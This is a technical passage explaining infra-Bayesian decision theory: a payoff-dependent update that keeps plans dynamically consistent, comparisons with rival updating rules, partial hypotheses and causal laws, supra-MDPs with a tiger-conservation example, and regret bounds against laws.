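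When the agent bets on the first urn and yellow pays 0, the plan "red" is worth 1/3 and the plan "black" is worth 0, so the agent plans to bet on red. Separate conditioning again values red at 1/3 and black at 0, so this time the agent keeps its plan, but only by luck. Separate conditioning depends only on the colours that remain possible, so it must give the same answer in both games even though the best plans differ.

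### The update, step by step

Conditioning each distribution separately discards how probable that distribution made the evidence and how much reward it expected if the evidence had been different. The agent now values black at 0 because one possible urn has no black balls. But the plan "black" still pays 1 on two-thirds of draws from that urn, because two-thirds of its balls are yellow.

The infra-Bayesian update keeps both facts by using a-measures, the scaled distributions with added constants introduced earlier. At the start, each distribution in the urn example has scale 1 and constant 0. The update then has three steps:

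1. Restrict each measure to the outcomes that fit the observation, without rescaling it. This leaves 1/3 on red and *q* on black.
2. Add to each constant the reward that the measure expected from the outcomes now ruled out. Yellow had probability 2/3 − *q* and paid 1, so the constant becomes 2/3 − *q*.
3. Renormalise the whole set as before, shifting the constants and rescaling so that, in the worst case, receiving nothing is worth 0 and full reward is worth 1.

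In this example, the third step changes nothing. The lowest constant is 0, at *q* = 2/3, and full reward is worth 1/3 + *q* + (2/3 − *q*) = 1 under every member of the set. The bets are now worth:

Red: 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q, or 1/3 in the worst case

Black: q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3

These are the values that the two plans had before the draw, so the agent still bets on black.

If yellow pays 0, the second step adds nothing. Full reward is worth 1/3 + *q*, which is 1/3 in the worst case, so the third step multiplies everything by three. The value of red rises from 1/3 to 1, and black stays at 0. The table also includes a yellow payoff of 0.5, where the agent's preference changes.

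| Yellow pays | Before the draw: red, black | Separate conditioning: red, black | Infra-Bayesian update: red, black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 |

A value of 1 for red means that betting on red raises the whole plan's worst-case value as much as receiving 1 for certain after "not yellow" would, even though the bet can still lose.

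Aryal and colleagues write the first two steps as one formula:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here L is 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and *g* is the reward for each outcome under the agent's plan. The product μL is the distribution μ restricted to the outcomes that fit, and μ((1 − L)g) is the reward expected from those that do not.

### Why the plan survives

Let *f* be the rewards that a plan gives if L happens, and *g* the rewards that it gives otherwise. Kosoy and Appel prove that

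E_H[f on L, g elsewhere] = E_H[0 on L, g elsewhere] + P × E_{H|L,g}[f]

where H|L,g is the updated infradistribution and

P = E_H[1 on L, g elsewhere] − E_H[0 on L, g elsewhere]

The left side of the first equation is the plan's value before the observation, and E_{H|L,g}[f] is its value afterwards. Neither P nor the other term on the right depends on *f*, so if P is positive, the agent ranks any two plans that agree outside L in the same order before and after observing L. This property, called *dynamic consistency*, implies that a plan that was best at the start is still best after the observation.

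Before the observation, the plan's value under an a-measure includes the expected rewards on L and off L. The first two steps of the update only move the off-L part from the measure to the constant, so the plan's value under each a-measure stays the same, and so does the minimum over the set. Renormalising then subtracts the same number from every plan's value and divides by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order.

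The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and vary continuously with the history, as discounted rewards normally do. L can be any finite record of actions and observations, or a noisy signal whose probability varies continuously with the outcome. The update must use the *g* that the agent's plan actually gives. Always setting *g* to zero produces the neatest analogy with ordinary probability, but it makes the agent stop caring about the other branches, and in the first urn game the agent would again switch to red.

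P takes the place of the probability of L and measures how much the agent's worst-case value depends on what happens after L. For "not yellow", P is 1 when yellow pays 1 and 1/3 when yellow pays 0. If P is zero, renormalisation fails and the update is undefined. This would happen if the agent knew nothing about any of the colours and yellow paid 0, because the urn might be entirely yellow and no bet on red or black could raise the worst-case value.

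With a single distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Suppose the urn holds equal numbers of red, black and yellow balls, and yellow pays 1. After the first two steps, red and black have 1/3 each and the constant is 1/3. Subtracting the constant and dividing by the remaining 2/3 gives red and black a probability of 1/2 each. If yellow pays 0, there is no constant to subtract, and the result is the same. The payoff for yellow affects the result only when the set contains distributions with different constants, since subtracting one number cannot remove them all.

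Two other features of Bayes' rule carry over. Updating on one observation and then on another gives the same result as updating on both at once. The agent can also update a weighted prior over several hypotheses by updating each hypothesis separately, multiplying its weight by its value of P, and then rescaling the weights to sum to one. If nothing the agent does after L matters under a hypothesis, that hypothesis has a P of zero, so its weight becomes zero.

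### Payoffs from branches that did not happen

A Bayesian can work out what the evidence implies before considering payoffs, but an infra-Bayesian agent can't fully separate the two steps. Suppose it gives weight 0.5 each to the urn with the unknown proportion and an urn with equal numbers of the three colours, then hears "not yellow". P is 2/3 for the second urn whatever yellow pays, but for the first urn it depends on what yellow would have paid.

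| Yellow pays | P, unknown urn | P, equal urn | New weight of unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/5 |

The same observation counts against the unknown urn in one game and in its favour in the other. The contrast is sharper for bets within the unknown urn. If yellow pays 0, the value of every bet on the remaining colours reaches its minimum when *q* is 0, so the updated agent chooses as if it were certain that the urn had no black balls. If yellow pays 1, the agent chooses as if it were certain that the urn had no yellow balls.

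The constants also depend on what the agent itself would have done in the other branches. Kosoy and Appel give an example in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent considers two environments and assigns no probabilities to them. In the first, COPY, it receives 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, REVERSE HEADS, it receives 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

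Suppose the agent would have answered "tails" if the coin had landed tails, but it lands heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of one half. If the agent conditions each environment separately, it is indifferent between the two answers, because each earns 0 in one of the environments. In the infra-Bayesian update, the tails branch, which did not occur, still contributes a constant of 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

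| Answer to heads | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should say "tails", as it would have planned before the toss. Renormalising changes the two worst cases to 0 and 0.5 but keeps their order.

Now suppose the agent would have mistakenly said "heads" in response to tails. The constant in COPY falls to 0. "Heads" is still worth 0.25, but "tails" is now worth 0, so the agent should say "heads". The update finds the best way to continue given what the agent would have done in other branches, but it can't correct a bad plan for a branch that the observation has already ruled out.

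The resulting behaviour is *updateless*. An updateless agent chooses a policy once, from its original point of view, and follows it whatever it observes. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor problem covered in a later section, this means paying money for the sake of a branch that did not happen. An infra-Bayesian agent with the right constants makes the same choices, but it can work out each decision when it arises. It must still know how well its policy would have done in the other branches, and the update rule doesn't make that any easier to calculate.

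A Bayesian agent can keep its posterior when its reward function changes, but an infra-Bayesian agent must recalculate its constants, because they record rewards under the old function.

### Rival ways to keep a plan

Epstein and Schneider proposed in 2003 to keep separate conditioning and restrict the credal sets instead. A set is *rectangular* with respect to an event if its members can be freely recombined. One can take the probability of the event from one member, the conditional probabilities within the event from a second, and those outside it from a third, and the result is always another member of the set. The worst case after the event is then independent of how likely the event was. If *p* is the event's probability, and F and G are the worst-case values inside and outside it, the whole plan is worth the lowest value of

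pF + (1 − p)G

This never falls when F rises, so the agent can't do better before the event by planning for a smaller F. On these sets, separate conditioning is dynamically consistent, and the infra-Bayesian update ranks options the same way if every member gives the event positive probability.

The three-colour urn is not rectangular, because more black balls make both "not yellow" and "black given not yellow" more likely. Making it rectangular would add one distribution under which the ball is certainly red and another under which red has probability 1/9, so the agent would no longer know that a third of the balls are red. If yellow pays 1 under both plans, "black" would be worth 0 before the draw and "red" 1/3. The agent would plan to bet on red and keep to it, but would give up "black", which guarantees 2/3 with the actual urn. Rectangularity also applies only to a schedule of observations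 fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover events outside that schedule.

Hanany and Klibanoff allow any credal set, but their rules apply Bayes' rule only to some of its members, chosen so that the earlier plan remains optimal. In the first urn game, where the plan was "black", the most inclusive of these rules keeps the distributions with at least as many black balls as red ones. Black then has a conditional probability between 1/2 and 2/3, so it is worth 1/2 and red is worth 1/3. If yellow pays 0 and the plan was "red", the rule keeps the distributions with at least as many red balls as black ones, and red is worth more than black.

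These rules also depend on payoffs. Hanany and Klibanoff show that the agent can't avoid this by always settling on equal probabilities for red and black, which would make it indifferent and give it no reason to switch. They add a third option to their own urn, a hedge that pays 19/36 whether the ball is red or black. To keep its plan, the agent must then give black a conditional probability of at least 19/36 when yellow pays 0, and at most 17/36 when yellow pays 1. They prove that no rule that leaves the agent with an ordinary credal set can be dynamically consistent in general if it ignores which options are available.

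Their version of dynamic consistency is weaker than Kosoy and Appel's. It requires only that the chosen plan remain optimal among the available plans that agree with it outside the event. Hanany and Klibanoff also prove that a rule that produces ordinary credal sets cannot preserve the order of *all* such plans. The infra-Bayesian update can preserve it because its results need not be credal sets. In the urn game where yellow pays 0.5, for example, the updated agent values a bet that pays 0.5 on black as highly as one that pays 1. An agent using a credal set would value the smaller bet half as much as the larger one.

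Mark Machina and David Schmeidler proposed this stronger kind of consistency as a definition in 1992. After an event, their agent ranks its options by ranking the complete plans that contain them, with the other branches held fixed. The infra-Bayesian update produces the same ranking and a mathematical object that the agent can carry forward and update again. Hanany and Klibanoff's approach has the advantage that the agent's beliefs remain a set of ordinary conditional probabilities. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach to other models of ambiguity aversion and to models based on regret. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for the maximin case.

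### Should evidence depend on payoffs?

Many people find it irrational for an agent that knows the ball is not yellow to care what yellow would have paid. This objection rests on *consequentialism*, the principle that choices after an event should depend only on what can still happen. Several theorems show that, under standard assumptions, an agent must maximize expected utility if it satisfies consequentialism and dynamic consistency and cares only about which outcome follows from each state of the world, not about when it learns the state. A maximin agent must therefore give up at least one of these three conditions. Separate conditioning gives up dynamic consistency, while Hanany and Klibanoff's rules and the infra-Bayesian update give up consequentialism.

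An extra option in the urn game strengthens the objection. Suppose yellow pays 0 and the agent knows in advance that after "not yellow" it may take a guaranteed 0.9 instead of betting. The updated agent values a bet on red at 1, so it refuses the 0.9. Yet if the urn has no yellow balls, the bet wins only a third of the time. An agent that conditioned each distribution separately would take the 0.9.

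The refusal follows from the original plan. Before the draw, betting on red is worth 1/3 whatever the urn contains. Taking the money is worth 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 in the worst case, an urn with no black balls, because the agent then gets the chance to take it only a third of the time. The agent therefore plans to bet on red under maximin, and the update preserves that choice even though it is too cautious. A weighted prior can remove the excess caution: if the agent gives a weight of more than one-ninth to the urn with equal numbers of each colour, it plans to take the money and does so.

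One reader of Kosoy and Appel's posts asked why the earlier self should be right and the later self wrong when they disagree. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective and nothing forces an agent to stick to its old ones. She thinks an agent would want dynamic consistency if it could make its later selves act well by its current standards. Dynamic consistency is also useful for learning, because regret bounds are defined relative to the prior, and an algorithm that stopped judging its choices by that prior midway could lose the guarantee.

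An agent can separate what it has learned from what it uses to decide. The first step of the update restricts each measure to the observation and doesn't involve payoffs, which enter through the constants and the renormalisation. The agent could store the restricted measures as its record of the evidence and calculate the constants only when it has to choose. It then need not confuse what it would like to be true with what it has observed, though a consequentialist would still object to the choice itself.

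Dynamic consistency is less attractive when an agent's later self reasons better than its earlier one. Kosoy accepts this for an agent that learns from its own computations. These computations may change its beliefs about the outside world in ways the usual update rule doesn't allow. The rule applies again if the agent treats their results as evidence. She also suspects that an agent may not always need the full update. In environments where it can get from any state to any other, it might do almost as well with a simpler rule that forgets everything except the current state.

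## Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

The earlier urn and coin examples involve only a draw or two, but an agent that acts for a long time needs hypotheses about whole histories. A set of distributions can describe some features of a history and leave the rest unspecified.

### The even bits of a sequence

Kosoy's example on AXRP is an infinite sequence of bits. Suppose the agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0 and has no idea about the odd-numbered bits. Its hypothesis is the set of all distributions over sequences that make the even-numbered bits 0 with probability 1. The set includes distributions under which the odd-numbered bits are fair coin flips, the binary digits of pi, or a sequence that no program can compute. The agent can hold other partial hypotheses alongside this one, such as one about the odd-numbered bits alone or one about whether neighbouring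 bits match, and give each a prior weight.

A single distribution has to predict the odd bits as well, and errors there can spoil a Bayesian's beliefs about the even bits, as Kosoy warned in her interview with Filan. Suppose that under hypothesis A, the even bits are always 0 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Under hypothesis B, each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.1. If every bit in the real sequence is 0, A gives each pair of bits a probability of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and B gives it 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so each pair multiplies the odds in favour of B by 8.1. The agent comes to believe that each even bit has a 0.1 probability of being 1, although A describes the even bits perfectly. If A and B had agreed about the odd bits, those predictions would have cancelled and the agent would have come to favour A. An agent that uses sets of distributions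 can keep each hypothesis's claim about the even bits and drop its claim about the odd ones.

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, had already proved that a forecaster can learn rules that describe only part of a sequence. In her example, the bits come in pairs and the second bit of each pair copies the first. For any countable collection of such rules, under some technical conditions, her theorem gives a single forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every rule in the collection that the true distribution satisfies. An adversary may choose the rest of the sequence, even in response to the forecasts. The construction treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. Each rule has gamblers who would profit if the rule were true and the prices kept violating it. The forecaster sets prices at which the gamblers as a group cannot profit, so violations of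 a true rule must shrink to zero.

A partial rule can also restrict every observation slightly. Suppose each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and each value always has a probability of at least 0.1. This rule holds for any process, however complicated, seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30 per cent of the time.

Some Bayesian predictors can learn partial rules too. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) examines Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a mixture of roughly all computable hypotheses, on sequences where each even bit copies the odd bit before it. On some of these sequences, whose odd bits are chosen using the predictor's own forecasts, its probability for the copied bit does not converge to 1. The mixture's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1, but a version that rescales them to add up to 1 learns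 every computable rule of this kind.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, extends this to rules that give a lower and an upper limit for the probability of the next bit. The predictor is a mixture with access to a reflective oracle, the idealised device described earlier. The proof compares it with a hypothesis that copies the mixture's own forecast whenever the rule permits that forecast, and otherwise moves it to the nearest permitted value. This hypothesis assigns a probability to every bit, and the oracle ensures that it belongs to the mixture's own class, so the dominance inequality applies. If *d* is the distance from a forecast to the permitted range, the expected sum of *d*² over all time is at most

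(K + C) × ln 2 / 2

where K is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and C is a constant. If K + C is 20, the bound is about 6.9.

Kusum's result weakens the claim that only sets of distributions can capture partial regularities. But an agent with limited computing power cannot consult a reflective oracle, and the theorem concerns a predictor that doesn't influence what it observes.

### Laws

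Once the agent acts, its hypotheses have to be laws, which give a set of distributions over histories for each policy. A *crisp causal law* builds these sets from a set of environments E. If μ^π is the distribution over histories that policy π produces in environment μ, the law Λ is

Λ(π) = closed convex hull of {μ^π : μ in E}

A law is causal if it comes from ordinary environments, which respond only to what has happened so far. Some Newcomb-like problems, covered in a later section, require non-causal laws.

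Gelb gives an example with two actions, a₀ and a₁, and two observations, o₀ and o₁. After a₀, environment μ₁ gives o₀ with probability 1/12, and environment μ₂ always gives o₀. For a policy that begins with a₀, the two environments give the four possible one-step histories these probabilities:

| History | Under μ₁ | Under μ₂ | Under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀, o₀ | 1/12 | 1 | 1/12 to 1 |
| a₀, o₁ | 11/12 | 0 | 0 to 11/12 |
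| a₁, o₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁, o₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The law therefore assigns this policy a line segment of distributions, whose midpoint gives o₀ a probability of 13/24. Suppose that o₀ gives a reward of 1, o₁ gives no reward, and a₁ leads to o₀ with probability 1/2 in both environments. The worst-case expected reward is 1/12 for beginning with a₀ and 1/2 for beginning with a₁, so the agent begins with a₁.

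Over several steps, this law covers a world that behaves like μ₁ throughout, one that behaves like μ₂ throughout, and one where a random draw at the start decides between them. It excludes a world that alternates between the two. To include that world, the agent has to add more environments to E.

### What remains of realizability

An environment μ *satisfies* a law Λ if, for every policy π, the distribution μ^π belongs to Λ(π). Infra-Bayesian guarantees require the true environment to satisfy at least one law in the agent's class. The agent doesn't need a hypothesis that fully describes the environment, or any way to identify the true distribution within the law's set. If each law comes from a single environment, the requirement is ordinary realizability.

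Appel and Kosoy use a version for repeated decisions, in which a model assigns each action a credal set over outcomes. The true environment is consistent with the model if, in every round and after any history, the distribution of outcomes lies in the set for the action taken. The distribution may differ from round to round, even for the same action, and may depend on the agent's past behaviour. One of their examples is a self-driving car, which can partly predict other cars from physics and common driving habits but cannot predict each driver's quirks. Its sensors cover only the area around it, and the mix of objects entering that area varies by day and place.

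Several models can be true at once. If a lever pays 0.8 on average in every round, the models "it pays at least 0.5" and "it pays at least 0.7" are both true. An agent with low regret against every model in its class gets an average reward close to or above the highest worst-case value among the true models, which is 0.7 here.

True laws can also be more useful together than separately. Suppose one law requires every even bit to be 0, and another requires each odd bit to equal the even bit that follows it. Neither law alone restricts the first bit, so a bet on it has a worst-case value of 0 under either law. Their intersection requires the first bit to be 0, but the agent can use this only if its class also contains the intersection, or another law at least as informative about the first bit. On AXRP, Kosoy described intersection as the "and" of a kind of logic in which the convex hull of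 two sets is the "or".

One can object that an infra-Bayesian agent still needs a true law among its hypotheses, just as a Bayesian agent needs the true environment among its own, and nothing guarantees that it has one. Kosoy replies that the hypothesis class probably still contains a non-trivial law that is a *coarsening* of the truth, meaning a less detailed description that the true environment satisfies, and that this is the whole point of the theory.

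An agent can satisfy the weakened assumption just by including the law that allows every response from the environment, because that law is always true. But if rewards depend only on observations, the worst-case value of every policy under this law is the lowest possible reward. No policy has any regret under the law, because no other policy could have guaranteed more. An agent with this as its only hypothesis therefore meets the theory's standard for successful learning, whatever it does. The agent can improve its worst case under this law only if the reward depends on its own actions. If pressing a lever reduces the reward by a tenth of a seed, the agent can be sure to avoid that loss by not pressing.

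The assumption is therefore nontrivial only if the class includes laws that are both true and informative. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit at an even position that it guesses correctly, and the true probability of a 0 at those positions depends on the history in a complicated way but stays between 0.92 and 0.99.

| Law | True? | Average reward it guarantees for guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Any bits may occur | Yes | 0 |
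| Each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Every even bit is 0 | No | None, though its worst-case value is 1 |

An exact Bayesian hypothesis would have to get the complicated dependence on history right, while an agent using the third law can ignore it and lose at most 0.09 per guess. This makes Kosoy's reply plausible, since weakening a false claim is usually much easier than finding the exact truth. But the reply is still a claim about the world, and no theorem shows that an agent's rewards depend on the regularities it can describe. Strict hypotheses such as the fourth law also fail easily, because a single exception makes them false.

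### Processes with uncertain transitions

Agents need a compact way to write down laws about long histories. The basic tool in Gelb's *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* is the *supra-MDP*, a Markov decision process in which each state and action leads to a credal set over next states. The agent observes the current state. An environment satisfies the supra-MDP if every transition follows some distribution in the set for the current state and action. The set depends only on that state and action, but which of its distributions the transition follows may depend on the entire history.

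Gelb's example is a population of Sumatran tigers that is either extant or extinct. Each year, a conservation group either prevents poaching or does nothing. If it prevents poaching, the probability of extinction that year is 0.06. If it does nothing, the probability depends on how well connected the subpopulations are, which is hard to measure. The probability is 0.2 at 25 per cent connectivity and 0.08 at 50 per cent, so the hypothesis allows any probability from 0.08 to 0.2.

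For a fixed number of steps, the agent can find the best policy by working backwards. At the last step, the value of a state is the highest immediate reward available there. At every earlier step *n*, the value is

V(s, n) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over θ in T(s, a) of E_θ[V(s′, n + 1)] ]

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, T(s, a) is the credal set, and s′ is the next state. (Gelb's printed formula uses losses and omits the current step's loss, which the total has to include.)

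Suppose a year with tigers is worth 1, or 0.9 if the group pays for management, and a year without them is worth 0. The calculation for three years, with tigers present at the start, runs from the bottom row of this table to the top.

| Year | Worst case if the group does nothing | Value if it manages | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 + 0.8 × 1.84 = 2.47 | 0.9 + 0.94 × 1.84 = 2.63 | Manage |
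| Second | 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.80 | 0.9 + 0.94 × 1 = 1.84 | Manage |
| Third | 1 | 0.9 | Do nothing |

The group manages the tigers for two years and does nothing in the third, when it has no later year to protect. If it knew that the probability of extinction without management was always 0.08, it would do nothing in all three years and expect 2.77, so caution can lower its expected value by up to 0.14. If the probability was 0.2, doing nothing throughout would bring only 2.44.

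The calculation is quick if the agent can easily find the worst distribution in each set. With two states, it only has to check the ends of an interval. With more states, it can check the corners of the set if there are finitely many.

Appel and Kosoy proved that if the process continues forever with discounted rewards and has finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The proof repeatedly replaces a policy's later behavior with the best policy from the state reached, which never lowers the worst-case value. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case value is 0.58 for managing every year and 0.36 for never managing, so the group always manages.

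Working backwards is valid because Murphy can choose a new distribution at every step. The resulting set of environments is rectangular, as Epstein and Schneider's consistent updating requires. This freedom makes some guarantees weaker than they need to be. Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent bets on heads for the first toss and tails for the second. If each correct bet pays 1, the agent's expected total is exactly 1, whatever the probability is. A supra-MDP lets the probability change between tosses, so it guarantees an expected total of only 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for the same bets.

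### Merging states

A supra-MDP can serve as a coarser version of an ordinary Markov decision process that is too large to use. The agent merges some of the detailed states. For each merged state and action, it collects the next-state distributions of all the detailed states inside, adds together the probabilities of next states that were merged with each other, and takes the closed convex hull of the resulting distributions.

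The tiger model can arise in this way from a process with three states: connected, fragmented and extinct. Suppose that doing nothing leads to these probabilities:

| Current state | Connected next year | Fragmented next year | Extinct next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Fragmented | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Merging "connected" and "fragmented" into "extant" gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.2 for the chance of extinction. No ordinary two-state process would be exact, because the chance of extinction depends on connectivity, which the merged state leaves out. The supra-MDP still describes the three-state process correctly, because its interval contains every possible chance of extinction.

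A policy's value in the full process is therefore at least its worst-case value in the merged one. If managing the tigers leads to extinction with probability 0.06 from either detailed state, the three-year policy above gets 2.63 in the full process. The group can be sure of this without knowing how connectivity changes, and knowing it could add at most 0.14. The states merged here have the same rewards. If their rewards differed, the agent could keep the guarantee by giving the merged state the lowest of their rewards for each action.

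This supports Kosoy's reply about coarsening, because every finite Markov decision process has true coarsenings, and an agent can use one without listing all the detailed states. How informative a coarsening is depends on which states it merges. If the agent also merged "extinct" with the other two states, the lowest reward and the guarantee would both be 0.

In one of their proofs, Appel and Kosoy use models that describe even less of the environment. Each model has one recommended action for each state and step, and allows anything to happen after any other action. For the recommended action, the only constraint is that the reward plus a score for the next state must average at least a certain amount. For example, a model of the tigers could have managing them as the recommended action in the first year. With a score of 1.84 for "extant" and 0 for "extinct", the average would have to be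 at least 2.63. (Appel and Kosoy scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1.) They show that every supra-MDP in the class they study has a substitute of this kind that is true whenever the original is. An agent with low regret against the substitute also has low regret against the original.

### Robust decision processes and games against nature

Researchers studied supra-MDPs before infra-Bayesianism, under the name *robust Markov decision processes*. Appel and Kosoy note that most learning research on these processes assumes that each set of distributions is a ball around a central one, and that the agent trains in the process made up of those central distributions, typically a simulation, before acting in the real one. This training requires an accurate simulation and realizability within it. Appel and Kosoy instead allow sets of other shapes and want the agent to learn from the real environment.

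A robust process is also equivalent to a *zero-sum stochastic game*, a zero-sum game in which the players' choices also determine how a shared state changes. At each step, the agent chooses an action. The other player, nature, sees the action and chooses a distribution from T(s, a), and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution. In the tiger game, nature would choose 0.2 whenever the group did nothing with years still to come. The group can't improve its guarantee by tossing a coin, as the agent betting on Ellsberg's unknown urn could, because nature moves after seeing the action.

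If each credal set has finitely many corners, nature only needs to choose among those corners, so algorithms and regret bounds for games of this type also apply to supra-MDPs. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the connection to arbitrary sets of distributions and to undiscounted total reward.

Not every crisp causal law comes from a supra-MDP, because the agent may not observe the full state. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* therefore adds partial observation. In a *supra-POMDP*, the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state, and a credal set describes its uncertainty about the initial state. Every crisp causal law has an equivalent supra-POMDP, whose hidden state consists of an environment that satisfies the law and the history so far. The agent is completely ignorant about which environment it starts in, but that environment never changes. In Gelb's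 example with μ₁ and μ₂, the agent would learn which of the two it was in only from later observations.

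## What can be learned, and how quickly

An infra-Bayesian agent starts with many laws and does not know which are true. It has learned a law if it does about as well as an agent that relied on that law from the start. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of this, as it does with ordinary environments.

### Regret against a law

The regret of a policy π against a law Λ is the law's *maximin value*, the highest worst-case expected reward that any policy can secure under it, minus the expected reward of π in the worst environment that satisfies the law:

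Reg(π, Λ) = max over π′ of E_Λ(π′)[r] − E_Λ(π)[r]

If the law comes from a single environment, this is ordinary regret. For repeated decisions, Appel and Kosoy define regret over T rounds as T times the maximin value of one round, minus the agent's lowest expected total reward.

When several laws are true, an agent with low regret against all of them can expect at least about the highest of their maximin values. Suppose that under one true law the bird's left lever gives a seed with probability at least 0.4, and under another the right lever gives one with probability at least 0.6. If the bird's regret over 10,000 presses is at most 200 against each law, the first law implies that it can expect at least 3,800 seeds, and the second implies at least 5,800, or nearly 0.6 a press.

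The bird may get more than this, but the benchmark doesn't require it to. If the left lever gives a seed every time but no law in the bird's class implies this, a bird that always presses right still has no regret.

### Why the benchmark is not the best policy in hindsight

Appel and Kosoy chose the maximin benchmark to avoid the exponential lower bound on regret against the best policy in hindsight. That bound comes from *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which studies games where the agent cannot see its opponent's actions.

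*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives a short proof of a similar result for policies that can respond to everything the opponent has done so far in the episode. In each of T episodes, the agent and its opponent both choose 0 or 1 at each of H steps. The agent earns 1 if their choices match at the last step and 0 otherwise. The opponent tosses a fair coin for every choice, so any agent's expected reward is 1/2 per episode.

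A policy designed in hindsight can do much better, because the opponent's first H − 1 choices (the opening) can identify the episode. If T is less than 2^(H−2), on average more than half the episodes have an opening that no other episode shares, and the policy can match the opponent's last choice in all of these. When episodes share an opening, the policy can pick their more common last choice and win at least half of them. It therefore wins at least 3/4 of all episodes on average, and the agent's regret is at least T/4. With 30 steps per episode, this holds for up to 268 million episodes.

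The hindsight policy only encodes the results of coin tosses, so there was nothing the agent could have learned. The game's maximin value is 1/2 per episode, and an agent that tosses a coin at the last step has no regret relative to that value.

Against a predictable opponent, an agent can meet the weaker benchmark while earning less than it could. If the opponent always ends with 1, the agent could earn 1 per episode, but an agent that tosses a coin still has no regret against the law that allows the opponent to do anything. An agent with low regret does better only if its class also contains a true law with a higher maximin value, such as "the opponent ends with 1 at least 90 per cent of the time".

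### Learnable classes of laws

A class of laws is *learnable* in the same sense as a class of environments, with regret against laws in place of ordinary regret. Given a prior that assigns each law a weight, a policy is *infra-Bayes-optimal* if it maximises the weighted average of its worst-case values:

sum over Λ of ζ(Λ) × E_Λ(π)[r]

where ζ(Λ) is the prior weight of Λ. Such a policy always exists if rewards vary continuously with the history, as discounted rewards do. Gelb proves that if a countable class of laws is learnable and the prior gives every law in it positive weight, then any family of infra-Bayes-optimal policies learns the class.

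The proof closely follows the one for ordinary environments. Take a family of policies that learns the class, and let ε be any small positive number. Since the weights sum to one, finitely many laws carry all but at most ε/2 of the total weight. The regret against each of these laws falls below ε/2 once the discount γ is close enough to 1, and the regret against each of the others is at most 1. The family's average regret is then below ε, so it goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

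The rest of the earlier argument applies unchanged. The infra-Bayes-optimal policies have an average regret at least as low. Their regret against each law is at most this average divided by the law's weight, so it also goes to zero.

The argument doesn't require a law to contain only one distribution, so it also works for sets. But the theorem gives no rate of learning, and it doesn't determine which classes are learnable. Traps remain a problem. In the earlier trap example, the first press decides all the rewards. If each environment is a separate law, no policy has low regret against both. Merging them into one law removes the regret but doesn't help the bird. If the bird cannot toss a coin, its worst-case reward is zero whichever lever it presses first, even if it knows the law.

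### Why laws carry probabilities

One reader of Gelb's posts found it strange to average over laws using probabilities but take the worst case within each law. Kosoy replied that average regret and worst-case regret are both standard in reinforcement learning, and that the infra-Bayesian versions are direct analogues. With a prior over laws, average regret is the difference between the agent's performance and that of an agent that already knows the true hypothesis, so it is a natural measure of how well the agent learns.

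The weights are also optional. Kosoy pointed out that her papers with colleagues prove *uniform* bounds, which hold for every hypothesis in the class and use no prior. If the agent instead has an infradistribution over laws, the resulting measure of regret includes average regret and worst-case regret as special cases.

When the class has no limit on complexity, a uniform regret bound is typically impossible. A prior that favours simple laws is useful here because it gives each law its own bound. If the average regret, weighted by the prior, is 0.001, the regret against a law with weight 1/8 is at most 0.008. For a law with weight 1/1000, the bound is 1, which is no guarantee, so the agent needs a longer horizon to get a useful one.

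### Imprecise bandits

We can say how fast an agent learns only after specifying the class of laws. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy studies repeated decisions in which the agent's choices don't change the options available later. Each option, or arm, has a credal set over outcomes, and nature has the same freedom within it as in the repeated decisions described earlier. The agent observes the outcome and knows how the reward depends on the arm and the outcome, but it doesn't know which credal set belongs to each arm.

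One of her examples is a program that sets a city's traffic lights each day. One road runs from a residential neighbourhood to the beach and another from the neighbourhood to the cinema. A third road crosses both, with traffic lights at each crossing. The program chooses how long each light stays red or green, then counts the trips on each road. Its reward is minus the total time drivers wait.

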